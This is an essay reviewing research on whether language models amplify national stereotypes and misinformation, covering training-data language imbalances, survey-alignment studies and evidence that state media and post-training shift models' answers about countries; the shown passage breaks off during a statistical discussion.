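# How language models can spread national stereotypes and misinformation by amplifying dominant views of nations

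## How a language model comes to describe a nation, and why this may be a risk

A language model is a program trained to continue text. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on language models, and people use them to write, translate and look things up, including whether a country is safe, what its people are like and which state owns a disputed island. Geographers, computer scientists and psychologists have begun to examine the answers. Much of their research raises the concern that models may repeat the most common views of a nation in their training text, and repeat them more often than that text does. This would spread national stereotypes (beliefs that people of a nation share a trait, applied to them because of their nationality) and misinformation (false or misleading factual claims, whether or not they are meant to deceive).

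Nigeria has more than 200 million people and some 500 languages, so a language model that answers "What is Nigeria like?" in four paragraphs has to leave out nearly everything. Much of what it includes depends on its training. The rest depends on the wording and language of the question, random sampling and sometimes a web search.

### From the question to the answer

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "Nigeria is best known for its", the likely candidates might be "oil", "music" and "corruption". *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers (Barolo, 2026), stresses that models sample from probabilities and do not look facts up, which is why an invented date can read as smoothly as a real one.

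The probabilities come from the large body of mostly web text on which a model is first trained. In this stage, called pre-training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, compares its prediction with the real token, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the real one likelier next time. It does this trillions of times. Training takes so much text because most sequences of even three or four words are rare, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) points out, and only the web supplies enough text to estimate their probabilities. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages, accounts for 85.3% of Dolma, one of the few large training collections published in full. A phrase about Nigeria that thousands of web pages repeat therefore becomes a likely continuation, while one that appeared only in a local paper with no website cannot become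 likely this way.

Pre-training yields a base model, which does little more than continue text. Given the question about Nigeria, it might add "What is Ghana like? What is Kenya like?", as if completing a list on a travel site. Post-training turns it into a chat model, the kind most people use. Developers first train the model on example answers. People, or other models, then compare pairs of its replies, and a second program learns to predict which reply they would prefer. Further training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. The model's answers about Nigeria then also depend on what the raters consider a good answer, and Barolo warns that the raters' particular preferences and cultural norms carry over into the output.

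A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours the most likely next token. The calculation raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives 60% to a continuation about crime in Nigeria and 40% to one about music. At a temperature of 1, it writes about crime in 60% of its replies. At 0.5, the share rises to 69%, and if the model always takes the most likely token, it writes about crime every time, even though the training text hasn't changed.

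Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) report a small experiment in *Geography According to ChatGPT* that shows how narrow a language model's output can get. They sent GPT-5.1 the request "Name a country, please" 200 times at a temperature of 0.3, and it answered Japan 168 times. When they changed the wording to "Please name a country", the most common answer became Canada, which appeared 104 times. A third country, Brazil, appeared only when they raised the temperature to 1.0.

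A model's answer also depends on the language of the question. *Same question, different history* (2026), an audit of how models credit disputed inventions, attributes this to the very unequal shares of languages in training text. (An audit sends a model many controlled questions and compares the answers.) FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages, holds more than 15 trillion tokens of English, while its companion for other languages holds about 3 trillion words across 1,868 combinations of language and script. The mix of sources also differs by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched both collections for state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. These outlets supplied 0.19% of the English pages in 2025 but 7.0% of the pages in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. A few newsrooms can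 therefore have far more weight in Hausa than in English, though the figure is no sign of propaganda, since nearly all the Hausa state-media pages came from outlets with editorial independence.

Asking a model about a country in the local language does not always make its answer more specific to that country. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions when asked in Arabic, compared with 46.5% when asked in English. Surveys show that people in those countries differ.

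Many chat models can also search the web. The model writes a structured request, and the software around it runs the search and adds the pages it finds to the text the model continues from. This gives the model facts newer than its training text, along with the slant of those pages. When Li and colleagues gave models one country's state media on a territorial dispute, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The shift was greatest with English-language material, which governments aim at foreigners.

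### The argument in four premises

None of this machinery is harmful in itself. To get from it to a risk takes an argument, and the argument has four premises:

1. What models learn from over-represents some views of nations.
2. Models give those views more weight than they had in the source text or in the population.
3. The resulting text misdescribes nations, by stereotype or by false claim.
4. Readers take the misdescription up, and enough people read it to matter.

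Each of these can hold while the others fail, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim of over-representation is that one view of Nigeria is dominant because of who publishes and who rates answers. The dominant view is the one that carries the most weight in what a model learned from, regardless of who holds it or how many people do. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham trace the imbalance to a time before computers, when atlases, gazetteers and encyclopaedias came mostly from Europe and North America and fixed what counted as knowledge about everywhere else. A count of the sources could refute the claim if it found that accounts by Nigerians from a range of groups had as much weight as some stated standard requires. Researchers can make that count only where developers publish their data. The developers of the best-known models keep the detailed composition of their data private,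 so the evidence for those models is indirect.

Amplification means giving a view more weight in the output than it has in a stated baseline, such as the training text or a surveyed population. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), on the use of AI in public deliberation, distinguishes bias in the data from "frequency bias", a tendency of the models to overplay whatever is common in the data. The temperature example shows one way this can happen even when the source is close to balanced. A model could also reproduce a badly skewed source in exact proportion, which would not be amplification. Measurements would refute the claim that a model amplifies a view if they showed that the view's share of the output was no larger than its share of the source.

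A dominant view may also be correct. Nigeria moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja in 1991, and old pages that name Lagos are still online. A model that answers "Abuja" every time amplifies the majority view beyond its share of pages, but this harms nobody. Showing that a model misdescribes a country therefore requires showing that its answers differ from statistics about the country or surveys of the people who live there.

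The format of a question also affects the answer. Kerche and colleagues sent ChatGPT 20.3 million queries of the type "Which country has smarter people, Germany, or Brazil?" and made it choose one. They acknowledge that this format, called a forced choice, suppresses nuance. ChatGPT gives no verdict when asked outright which region is best or worst, according to FlowingData's account of the research, *Regional biases and stereotypes in ChatGPT models* (2026). A forced choice can therefore reveal a leaning that ordinary users seldom see stated explicitly. If ChatGPT answered open questions accurately and with suitable qualifications, the leaning would still exist, but much less of it would reach readers.

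The premise about readers depends partly on how many people use language models. More than half of American adults reported using them in 2025, according to a survey that Kerche and colleagues cite. But using a model does not mean believing what it writes. Someone who grew up in Kano can dismiss a bad paragraph about Nigeria, and someone who already held the stereotype learns nothing new from it. Experiments in which readers' opinions of a nation did not change would count against the premise. So would usage records showing that hardly anyone asks about nations, unless views of nations also reached readers through other requests, such as stories or travel plans.

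The argument depends more on some of its four premises than on others. Without amplification, there is still a weaker worry that models carry an existing skew to a very large audience. Without over-representation, a model could still present a slightly more common view as the only one. But if the descriptions are accurate, or if nobody adopts them, there is no basis for the worry about stereotypes and misinformation.

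### The rival view

Many people think these answers simply reflect what the models learned from. Models learned from what people wrote, so an unflattering picture of Nigeria existed before the model did, and FlowingData treats it as expected that the output "reflects the inputs". This view deserves more respect than it usually gets from critics, some of whom slip into it themselves. Kerche and Graham (2026), for example, titled their article *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, but its opening sentence describes answers that "mirror" old biases. Amplifying biases is different from mirroring them, and only a measurement against a baseline can show which the model does.

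*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) accepts that models mainly mirror web content, but considers this dangerous because that content may reflect society badly. On this account, models do not amplify the dominant views of a nation beyond their share of web content, but they can still over-represent those views relative to how common they are in society.

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, reject the idea that models mirror their training data. They argue that studies typically find stronger biases in the output than in the training data or the people who produced it, and that some biases, such as a preference for text written by other models, are unlikely to come from the data at all. Their examples mostly concern race, gender, dialect and reasoning, so the argument needs separate evidence for nations. The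 Japan and Canada result gives it some support, since it is hard to see what fact about the web would make Japan the natural answer when "please" comes last and Canada when it comes first. But that result comes from naming a country, which involves much less than describing one.

A stronger version of the opposing view is that language models may be fairer than the media they replace. The philosopher Dan Williams, quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), calls them a "technocratising" force because he thinks social media moved influence from experts to the crowd and language models move some of it back. The *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch tested a version of this claim in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, using tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and political beliefs. He found that every major chatbot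 nudged people away from the extremes and towards positions closer to those of experts. Chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories that are over-represented among people who post on social media, according to the excerpt in The Living Library.

Applied to nations, this changes the baseline to what a reader would otherwise see. Suppose someone's only other source on Nigeria is a feed of kidnapping and fraud stories. Four bland paragraphs that mention the film industry, the languages and the oil revenue would probably leave that person better informed, even if they gave some views more weight than the web does. A model can amplify some views relative to its training text and still improve on a reader's usual sources.

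It is unclear whether the improvement holds for nations. Burn-Murdoch drew on the Cooperative Election Study, an American political survey, as Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes, and the analysis concerned political opinions, not portraits of countries. Expert opinion is also a less neutral standard for nations than for vaccines, because the recognised experts on a country may live and publish elsewhere, an imbalance that Kerche and colleagues describe. *Nationality Bias in Text Generation* (2023) compared stories by GPT-2, a model from 2019, with articles from online newspapers and magazines about the same nationalities, and found that the model's stories were more negative overall. But GPT-2 was a base model, with no post-training to restrain it, and was far weaker than the models in common use now, so the result is poor evidence about today's chat models.

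## Whose view is the dominant one?

Critics of language models often write that the models repeat "the majority view" of a country, without stating whose majority they mean. The phrase can refer to at least five things:

- the view in most of the training text that mentions the country
- the view of most people who live there
- the view of most people on Earth
- the view that a state has published most often
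- the view that raters prefer when they compare a model's answers

Only residents and the world's population can hold a majority view in the ordinary sense, because the other three meanings are based on counts of pages, press releases or ratings rather than people. Even "most people on Earth" is ambiguous. A researcher who averages the results of 90 national surveys gives Iceland as much weight as India, and so measures the average country's view rather than the average person's.

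All five differ for Azerbaijan, a country of about ten million people on the Caspian Sea. Outsiders such as sports reporters at the Baku Grand Prix, energy analysts and war correspondents write most of the English pages about it, so the typical page is probably about racing, oil or the conflict with Armenia. Residents who write in Azerbaijani have more reason to discuss rents, schools and exams. But people who post online tend to be younger and more urban than the rest of the population, so they are not the national majority. The government has its own account, which domestic media repeat. Most people on Earth have no view of Azerbaijan. A rater in Ohio who has never been there, comparing a chat model's replies about the country, will presumably choose whichever sounds polite and plausible.

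A model could therefore follow "the majority" in one sense and contradict it in the other four.

### Who writes the text

The imbalance between outsiders and residents starts with the amount of text in each language. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) lists each language's share of a 2025 Common Crawl snapshot beside its estimated number of speakers. The last column below is the share divided by the number of speakers, scaled so that English equals 1.

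| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | Text per speaker (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,528 | 44.83% | 1 |
| German | 134 | 6.01% | 1.5 |
| Basque | 0.8 | 0.031% | 1.3 |
| Azerbaijani | 24 | 0.062% | 0.09 |
| Hindi | 609 | 0.19% | 0.01 |
| Hausa | 94 | 0.0027% | 0.001 |

English has about 720 times as much text as Azerbaijani. If only one English page in 720 were about Azerbaijan, there would be as much English text about the country as Azerbaijani text on all subjects.

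Having few speakers does not necessarily put a language at a disadvantage. Basque has fewer than a million speakers and more text per speaker than English, while Hausa, with 94 million speakers, has about a thousandth as much. The table is limited as evidence about viewpoints, because developers filter and reweight web text before training, and many Nigerians and Azerbaijanis write in English or Russian. Pages in the same language can also express opposing views.

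### Whose survey answers the models resemble

When a model's training data is private, researchers study its output. They usually give the model questions from an international survey and compare its answers with those of people in each country.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, gave an Anthropic chat model 2,556 multiple-choice questions and compared the probability it assigned to each option with the share of people in different countries who chose it. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its training text was in English, and the people whose feedback shaped its post-training were mainly North Americans.

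The model's answers were closer to American opinion than to any other country's, but they still did not match it closely. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of just over 1%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans chose the economy, as did 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians. The model favored the same answer as most Americans but gave almost no weight to the minority's answer.

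In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) compared five OpenAI models with 107 countries and territories on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their answers to ten survey questions. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. The researchers prompted the models to answer the same questions as "an average human being", using ten different wordings for all but the oldest model. GPT-4o's answers placed it 0.20 units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 3.95 from Ghana and 4.10 from Jordan. Taken literally, the prompt calls for something like the view of most people on Earth, which Finland's answers represent poorly.

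Google's Gemma-4-31B, a newer model, made a similar error. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked it to answer as a typical human, and its answers placed it among the Catholic European countries on the map.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) made the broadest recent comparison with survey opinion in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They used 144 questions from the World Values Survey in 66 countries and asked eight models to state what percentage each option should get. They compared the models' percentages with the survey's using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of percentages into the other. They divided this distance by its largest possible value and subtracted the result from 1, so identical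 distributions score 1 and opposite extremes score 0. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, against 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt.

Scores like these need a baseline, because a country whose people answer much like the rest of the world will match almost any set of answers. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that most correlations between the World Values Survey answers of the countries it studied were between 0.7 and 0.95. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared each country with the average human answer. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia matched the average better than they matched DeepSeek-R1, so their high scores don't show that the model favours them. The United States matched both about equally well. Some rich countries matched the model better than they matched the average, but most countries, especially developing ones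 such as Egypt, Myanmar and Libya, matched the model worse. Against this baseline, it is clearer that the model underrepresents many countries than that it favours the United States.

A model does not necessarily reflect the views of the country that built it. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.817 for China when the questions were in English. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured the distance between models' survey answers and those of six countries. It found that the answers of another DeepSeek model, V3.1, were much closer to those of the United States (a distance of 52) than to those of China (258). The distances for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 87 and 237. However, Kan, He and colleagues report in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (2026) that Western models put autonomy first, while Chinese models favour harmony. Models may rank a few core values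 differently even if they give similar answers to a long questionnaire.

Calling the dominant view "American" can be misleading, because a model's default view may be closer to its own estimate of American views than to what Americans report. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used 150 everyday scenarios, each pairing a behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, with a situation. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies, mostly students, had rated how appropriate each one was. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the scenarios with no society named. In three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to the model's own ratings for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But when the defaults were compared with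 people's actual ratings, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th.

The default view in that study was how each model portrayed America, which does not quite match how Americans see it, so calling it "the view of most Americans" would be inaccurate. It could come from text about American life, whether or not Americans wrote it, or from what raters like to read.

### What happens when the prompt names a country

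Asking a model for a Jordanian or Russian view often helps. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a person born and living in a given country, the average distance between its answers and that country's fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and Jordan's fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the answers improved for only 71% of countries and territories. Taiwan's distance grew from 2.40 to 3.94. GPT-4o's default answers were already close to Finland's, and the prompt increased that distance from 0.20 to 2.43.

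Asking a model for a country's perspective can also produce a stereotype. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it mostly chose "depends on the situation" and gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability of "unacceptable" rose to 73.9%, and the written answer cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. "Acceptable" got 0.5%, though 42% of Russians choose it. Only about 31% of Russians choose "unacceptable", about the same share as among Americans.

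In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, GPT-5 was told to answer as an average person from Japan. Its distance from the United States rose from 87 to 318, but its distance from Japan hardly changed, going from 255 to 253. When told to answer as an average Iranian, it ended up closer to China (84) than to Iran (203). The prompts seem to have made its answers less American without making them very specific to Japan or Iran. DeepSeek V3.1 did much better as a Japanese respondent, cutting its distance from Japan from 252 to 98.

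Models can also understate national differences. On everyday norms, the four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested spread the 90 societies less than half as far apart as the survey did. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting, possibly because people write more openly about how countries differ on these, but write little about whether, for example, Peruvians mind a stranger reading a newspaper. The Russian stereotype also concerned sexual morality, a subject on which models have many generalisations to draw on.

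Their estimates were also somewhat more accurate for more developed societies, but much of that difference, and in some analyses all of it, disappeared after controlling for how typical each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. The difference is therefore not direct evidence of which societies the training text underrepresents, since a model can do well on a country, as with Chile, simply because the country is typical.

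Changing the language of the prompt has given mixed results. Durmus and colleagues found that asking questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make their model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Liu and colleagues, using newer models and a different method of eliciting answers, found that the local language helped in over 82% of 240 comparisons. DeepSeek-R1's score for China rose from 0.817 to 0.850 when the prompt was in Chinese, and to 0.883 when the prompt also told it to answer as a Chinese person. But changing the language can't distinguish between countries that speak the same one. None of the models in the everyday-norms study reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

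The language of real conversations may matter too. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude's Values Are Different Depending on Which Language You're Using*, describes Anthropic's analysis of 309,815 conversations with three Claude models. Anthropic's researchers think uneven training data could lead Claude to express different values in different languages, and they aren't yet sure how much of this variation is desirable. If a model's values do vary by language, it has no single default view, and a study in English describes only what English-speaking users get.

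Abels and colleagues found a more reliable way to predict a country's answers, though it requires survey data. They took real respondents from a country such as Ghana, turned each person's answers on topics such as religion and authority into a short description, and had the model answer new questions as that person. They then averaged the answers from many of these "value personas" to get a prediction for the country. (A further step, calibration, restored some of the variety that the answers lacked.) These predictions were usually more accurate than those from prompts that gave only the country's name, and they improved most for countries such as Ghana that the models otherwise represented badly.

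This suggests that the models can reproduce Ghanaian opinion fairly well when given Ghanaian values, but that they link those values only weakly to the word "Ghana". This is worrying for descriptions of nations, because an ordinary user supplies only the country's name.

### Which countries models choose for themselves

A model may also favour some countries simply by mentioning them more often. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues wrote 1,320 questions about culture that leave the choice of country open, on 66 topics from folklore to labour. They put the questions to eight models in 24 languages, which gave 10,560 answers per language. They then used GPT-4o mini to identify the countries each answer referred to.

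The models referred most often to countries where the language of the question is official. The number of references to these countries averaged 66% of the number of answers, ranging from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese, a language of north-east India. Most of these references were to the largest or richest country where the language is official. In French, 4,656 of 5,956 were to France, although French is an official language in about two dozen countries, most of them in Africa. In English, 3,046 of 3,223 were to the United States, India and the United Kingdom. The remaining 177 were to all the other countries with English as an official language, including Nigeria, Canada and Australia.

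Among the other countries, the models referred to Japan most often. Excluding each country's own official languages, Japan averaged 577 references per language, the United States 414, India 197, China 170 and France 153. Germany and the United Kingdom each averaged fewer than 100. Even in English, the models referred to Japan more often than to the United States (2,893 times compared with 2,028). The order varied by language, and the United States led in Korean, Swahili and Hausa. A simple preference for the West would not explain why Japan came first or why India and China ranked above France.

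Several of the eight models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are well behind today's best. But the newer GPT-5.1 also showed a preference for Japan, mostly naming it in the experiment by Janowicz and colleagues, at least with one wording of the request.

Much of this preference appears after pre-training. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight open models before and after post-training, using the English questions. On average, references to Japan rose from 148 to 341 and references to the United States from 299 to 343. But the base models left an average of 243 questions unanswered and the chat models only 13, so the chat models had more answers in which to mention any country. Per hundred answered questions, references to Japan rose from about 14 to 26, while references to the United States fell from 28 to 26. Individual models differed from these averages. In OLMo-2-32B,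 whose developers publish its intermediate versions, references to Japan rose from 61 to 361 after training on example answers, then fell to 221 after the later steps. It is not known why the example answers would have this effect.

A model could write about Japan more than any other country and still describe it entirely as foreigners do. Its answer about the tea ceremony may draw on a tea school in Kyoto or a travel blog in California, and a count of country mentions would be the same in either case. The finding "not simply Western" therefore describes only how often models mention each country. In survey comparisons of values, models' default answers are still closer to those of people in rich Western countries than to those of people in Egypt, Jordan or Ghana.

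### What the first premise can claim

The evidence for over-representation is strong when it comes to who writes. English and German have far more web text per speaker than Hindi or Hausa, as anyone can check in a public crawl. One objection is that equal text per speaker is an arbitrary standard, since a model also needs medical papers and software manuals, which people mostly write in English. This objection is reasonable for medicine but much weaker for descriptions of northern Nigeria.

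The survey evidence supports the premise less directly. Studies with different questions and models agree that default answers resemble some populations more than others, though they disagree about whether Americans or Finns come closest. But these studies measure only output, so they can't show whether the resemblance was already in the training text or came from the raters. Part of the resemblance also reflects how typical a country is.

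The surveys also don't test the premise directly, because they cover opinions on authority, religion and sex outside marriage rather than views of what a country such as Nigeria is like. A model whose answers about authority resemble those of Finns might still describe Nigeria much as Nigerians do, or it might describe any country that respects authority as backward. The second possibility is a reasonable worry, but it needs evidence from how models describe countries.

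The premise therefore holds for languages and the people who write in them, but for views of nations it is plausible and supported only by indirect evidence. None of these studies tested it directly, though researchers could do so with public training collections. They could sample a few thousand pages that describe Azerbaijan, record who wrote each one and in which language, and compare how the pages portray the country with a survey of residents.

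## Does the skew come from the training text or from later training?

A chat model that praises China's legislature may have learned to do so from web pages during pre-training, or later from the example answers and ratings that its developer chose. Survey comparisons of finished models can't distinguish between these sources. Post-training can change which countries a model mentions, as the rise in references to Japan showed, but a model can mention a country more often without favouring it.

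Where the skew comes from affects which remedies would help. If it comes from the training text, a developer in California could pass on a foreign government's phrasing without knowing it, and would have to filter or rebalance an enormous number of pages to stop. If it comes from post-training, the source is a much smaller set of examples and rating instructions, which the developer controls and could publish.

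Two works from 2026 give opposite answers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*) traces pro-government answers to the training text. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent) concludes that models learn during post-training to take countries' sides.

### State media in the training text

Waight and colleagues argue that a government with control over its press fills the web with free and repetitive text, which crawlers collect and models then learn. They developed the argument in five studies of China and a sixth that compares 37 countries. China suited the research because they could identify news text that the government had scripted or selected for publication, which they call state-coordinated media. They had 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from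 Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

In the first study, they looked for this material in CulturaX, a public training collection that others had cleaned from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part has about 189 million documents. They counted a document as a match if its five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with those of a state-coordinated article. This measure is 0 when two texts share no sequences and 1 when they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the threshold. One judged that in 85.6% of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant's figure was 94.8%.

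About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched passages from state-coordinated media. Among documents that name certain political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name, while the rate for documents about football or the weather was close to the overall rate. Waight and colleagues note that 1.64% is 41 times the share of documents hosted on Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison slightly overstates the difference, because it compares documents containing copied passages with whole pages from one website. When they searched for Wikipedia passages in the same way, they still found 12 times as many matches for state-coordinated media.

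Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official websites would miss most of them. But a matching page isn't necessarily all propaganda, since most of the pages share only some passages with a state article, and many combine unrelated items. A page that quotes an official communiqué at length to criticize it could also match.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training text private, so in the second study Waight and colleagues tested what five of these companies' models had memorised. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and counted how often the models produced a near copy of the rest. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

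The models could very probably finish the official phrases because they had seen them in training, since those phrases were harder to guess than ordinary ones. The researchers counted the different ways each opening continued in a sample of web text. They found only one continuation for 44% of the ordinary openings, compared with about 6% of the state-coordinated ones. These counts don't show whether seeing the phrases in training affected the models' answers about China.

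### What happens when researchers add the text

The third study addresses that question directly, because in it the researchers changed the text themselves. They used Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the government
- other articles from the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
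- web documents from CulturaX without state-coordinated passages

Every version then had the same short post-training in English. Each version answered 144 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese, as did a Llama model that had received only the post-training. GPT-4o judged which of the two answers was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text made no difference, the version trained on it should give the more favourable answer about half the time. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles did so almost 80% of the time.

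The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Some of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and some is specific to the scripts. The researchers also asked each version of the model, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. After 64,000 training examples, the version trained on ordinary web text answered that it is, while the one trained on scripted news denied it and described China as a democratic country. The effect was weaker in English, and it also appeared in Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese. Answers about other countries changed much less.

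This is the best evidence that state media can change a model's answers, but it can't show how much they have changed those of ChatGPT or Claude. Llama was trained on the scripted articles at the end of its pre-training, and text used late in training tends to affect a model more. The added text was also entirely scripted news, whereas matching documents make up less than 2% of Chinese CulturaX. The 80% figure counts how often an answer was more favourable, and the difference could be a single adjective. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1, so at least the direction of the change doesn't depend on one model.

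### Asking in another language

If commercial models have learned from the same material, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers. Nine research assistants then compared the answers without knowing which language each prompt was in. They rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on other questions, the latter being about what guessing would give.

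GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the article appeared, but newer and larger models in the study showed a bigger gap. An AI judge rated the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to China 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, as one would expect if they had learned from a press that treats those governments gently. Waight and colleagues' companion website reports replications of the memorisation test and both language comparisons with models that were current at publication.

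The fifth study used real questions that mention Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, because researchers' questions can be unlike those people actually ask. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap between the languages remained. Waight and colleagues also estimated that 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a request about Chinese politics. Of the requests of this kind that they examined, about 30% were for information or an opinion, and nearly half were for new text, such as work documents or school essays, so students may hand in essays that contain a model's favourable phrasing.

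A simpler explanation for the language gap is that people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, whatever the state does. The sixth study helps to test this. It covers 37 countries, such as Iceland, Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Waight and colleagues asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with press freedom scores. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than those in English. Where it was freest, the answers differed little or were slightly more critical in the national language.

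Ordinary patriotism would make answers warmer in Danish as well as in Turkmen, so it doesn't explain this pattern. Other differences might, since countries with little press freedom also differ from Denmark in wealth, in how much text they put online and in what citizens dare to write. A Turkmen blogger who keeps quiet out of fear makes the training text more favourable to the government, even if the government wrote none of that text. Developers may also post-train models differently in different languages, using different examples and raters. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study alone has more benign explanations, and rest their case on all six together. That seems reasonable for the claim that state control of the media affects the answers, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

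### Base models that take no side

If models learned from their training text to favour certain countries, base models should already favour them. Bladon and Bent tested this with seven base models and the chat models their developers made from them. Three pairs came from Western companies (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu).

The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about conflicts between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. One side claims a navigation error, and the other says the incursion was deliberate. The researchers filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They also reversed the order of the names and varied which country was the aggressor, so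 that a habit of choosing the first option wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for one country.

A model that really prefers one country should name that country in answer to one of a scenario's two questions and the other country in answer to the second. In their main analysis, Bladon and Bent kept the 31 scenarios that met this condition in at least 70% of model-language combinations. This filter could exaggerate the leanings, because it selects scenarios on which models lean consistently. But when they lowered the threshold to 50%, which excluded only four scenarios, the effects stayed in the same direction.

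They report the preferences in log-odds. If a model gives probability *p* to the answer that favours China and *q* to the answer that favours the other country, the log-odds are ln(*p*/*q*). A score of 0 means the model favours neither country. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. A negative score means the model favours the other country.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most. Its base model scored −0.15, which was not significantly different from 0, and its chat model scored +2.91. The odds went from slightly below even to about 18 to 1, a 21-fold change. The other Chinese models gave much less striking results in English:

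| Model | Developer | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models became less favourable to China after post-training, by 0.72 to 2.04. If that is the direction to expect from Western developers, then six of the seven models, all but Yi, moved in line with where their developer is based.

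Qwen's preference also kept its direction when Bladon and Bent reworded the question and when they told the model to answer as neutrally as possible, though the neutrality instruction cut the score for the first question from +3.09 to +1.37. When they replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen rated "Zhaodong", a name meant to sound Chinese, highest and "Bretherland" lowest. Zhaodong isn't a real country, so Qwen can't have been repeating claims about it, but the model must have learned from some text that the name sounds Chinese.

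### How far seven pairs of models can go

The Qwen result is hard to dismiss, but the evidence for the general claim is much weaker. If post-training moved models towards or away from their makers' side at random, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur one time in eight (*p* = 0.125). A test that accounts for the size of each change gave *p* = 0.032. GLM, one of the six, is a doubtful case. Its base model behaved so unlike the other base models that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already absorbed some post-training data, and its chat model moved only from unfavourable to nearly neutral. Without GLM, the split is five to one, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

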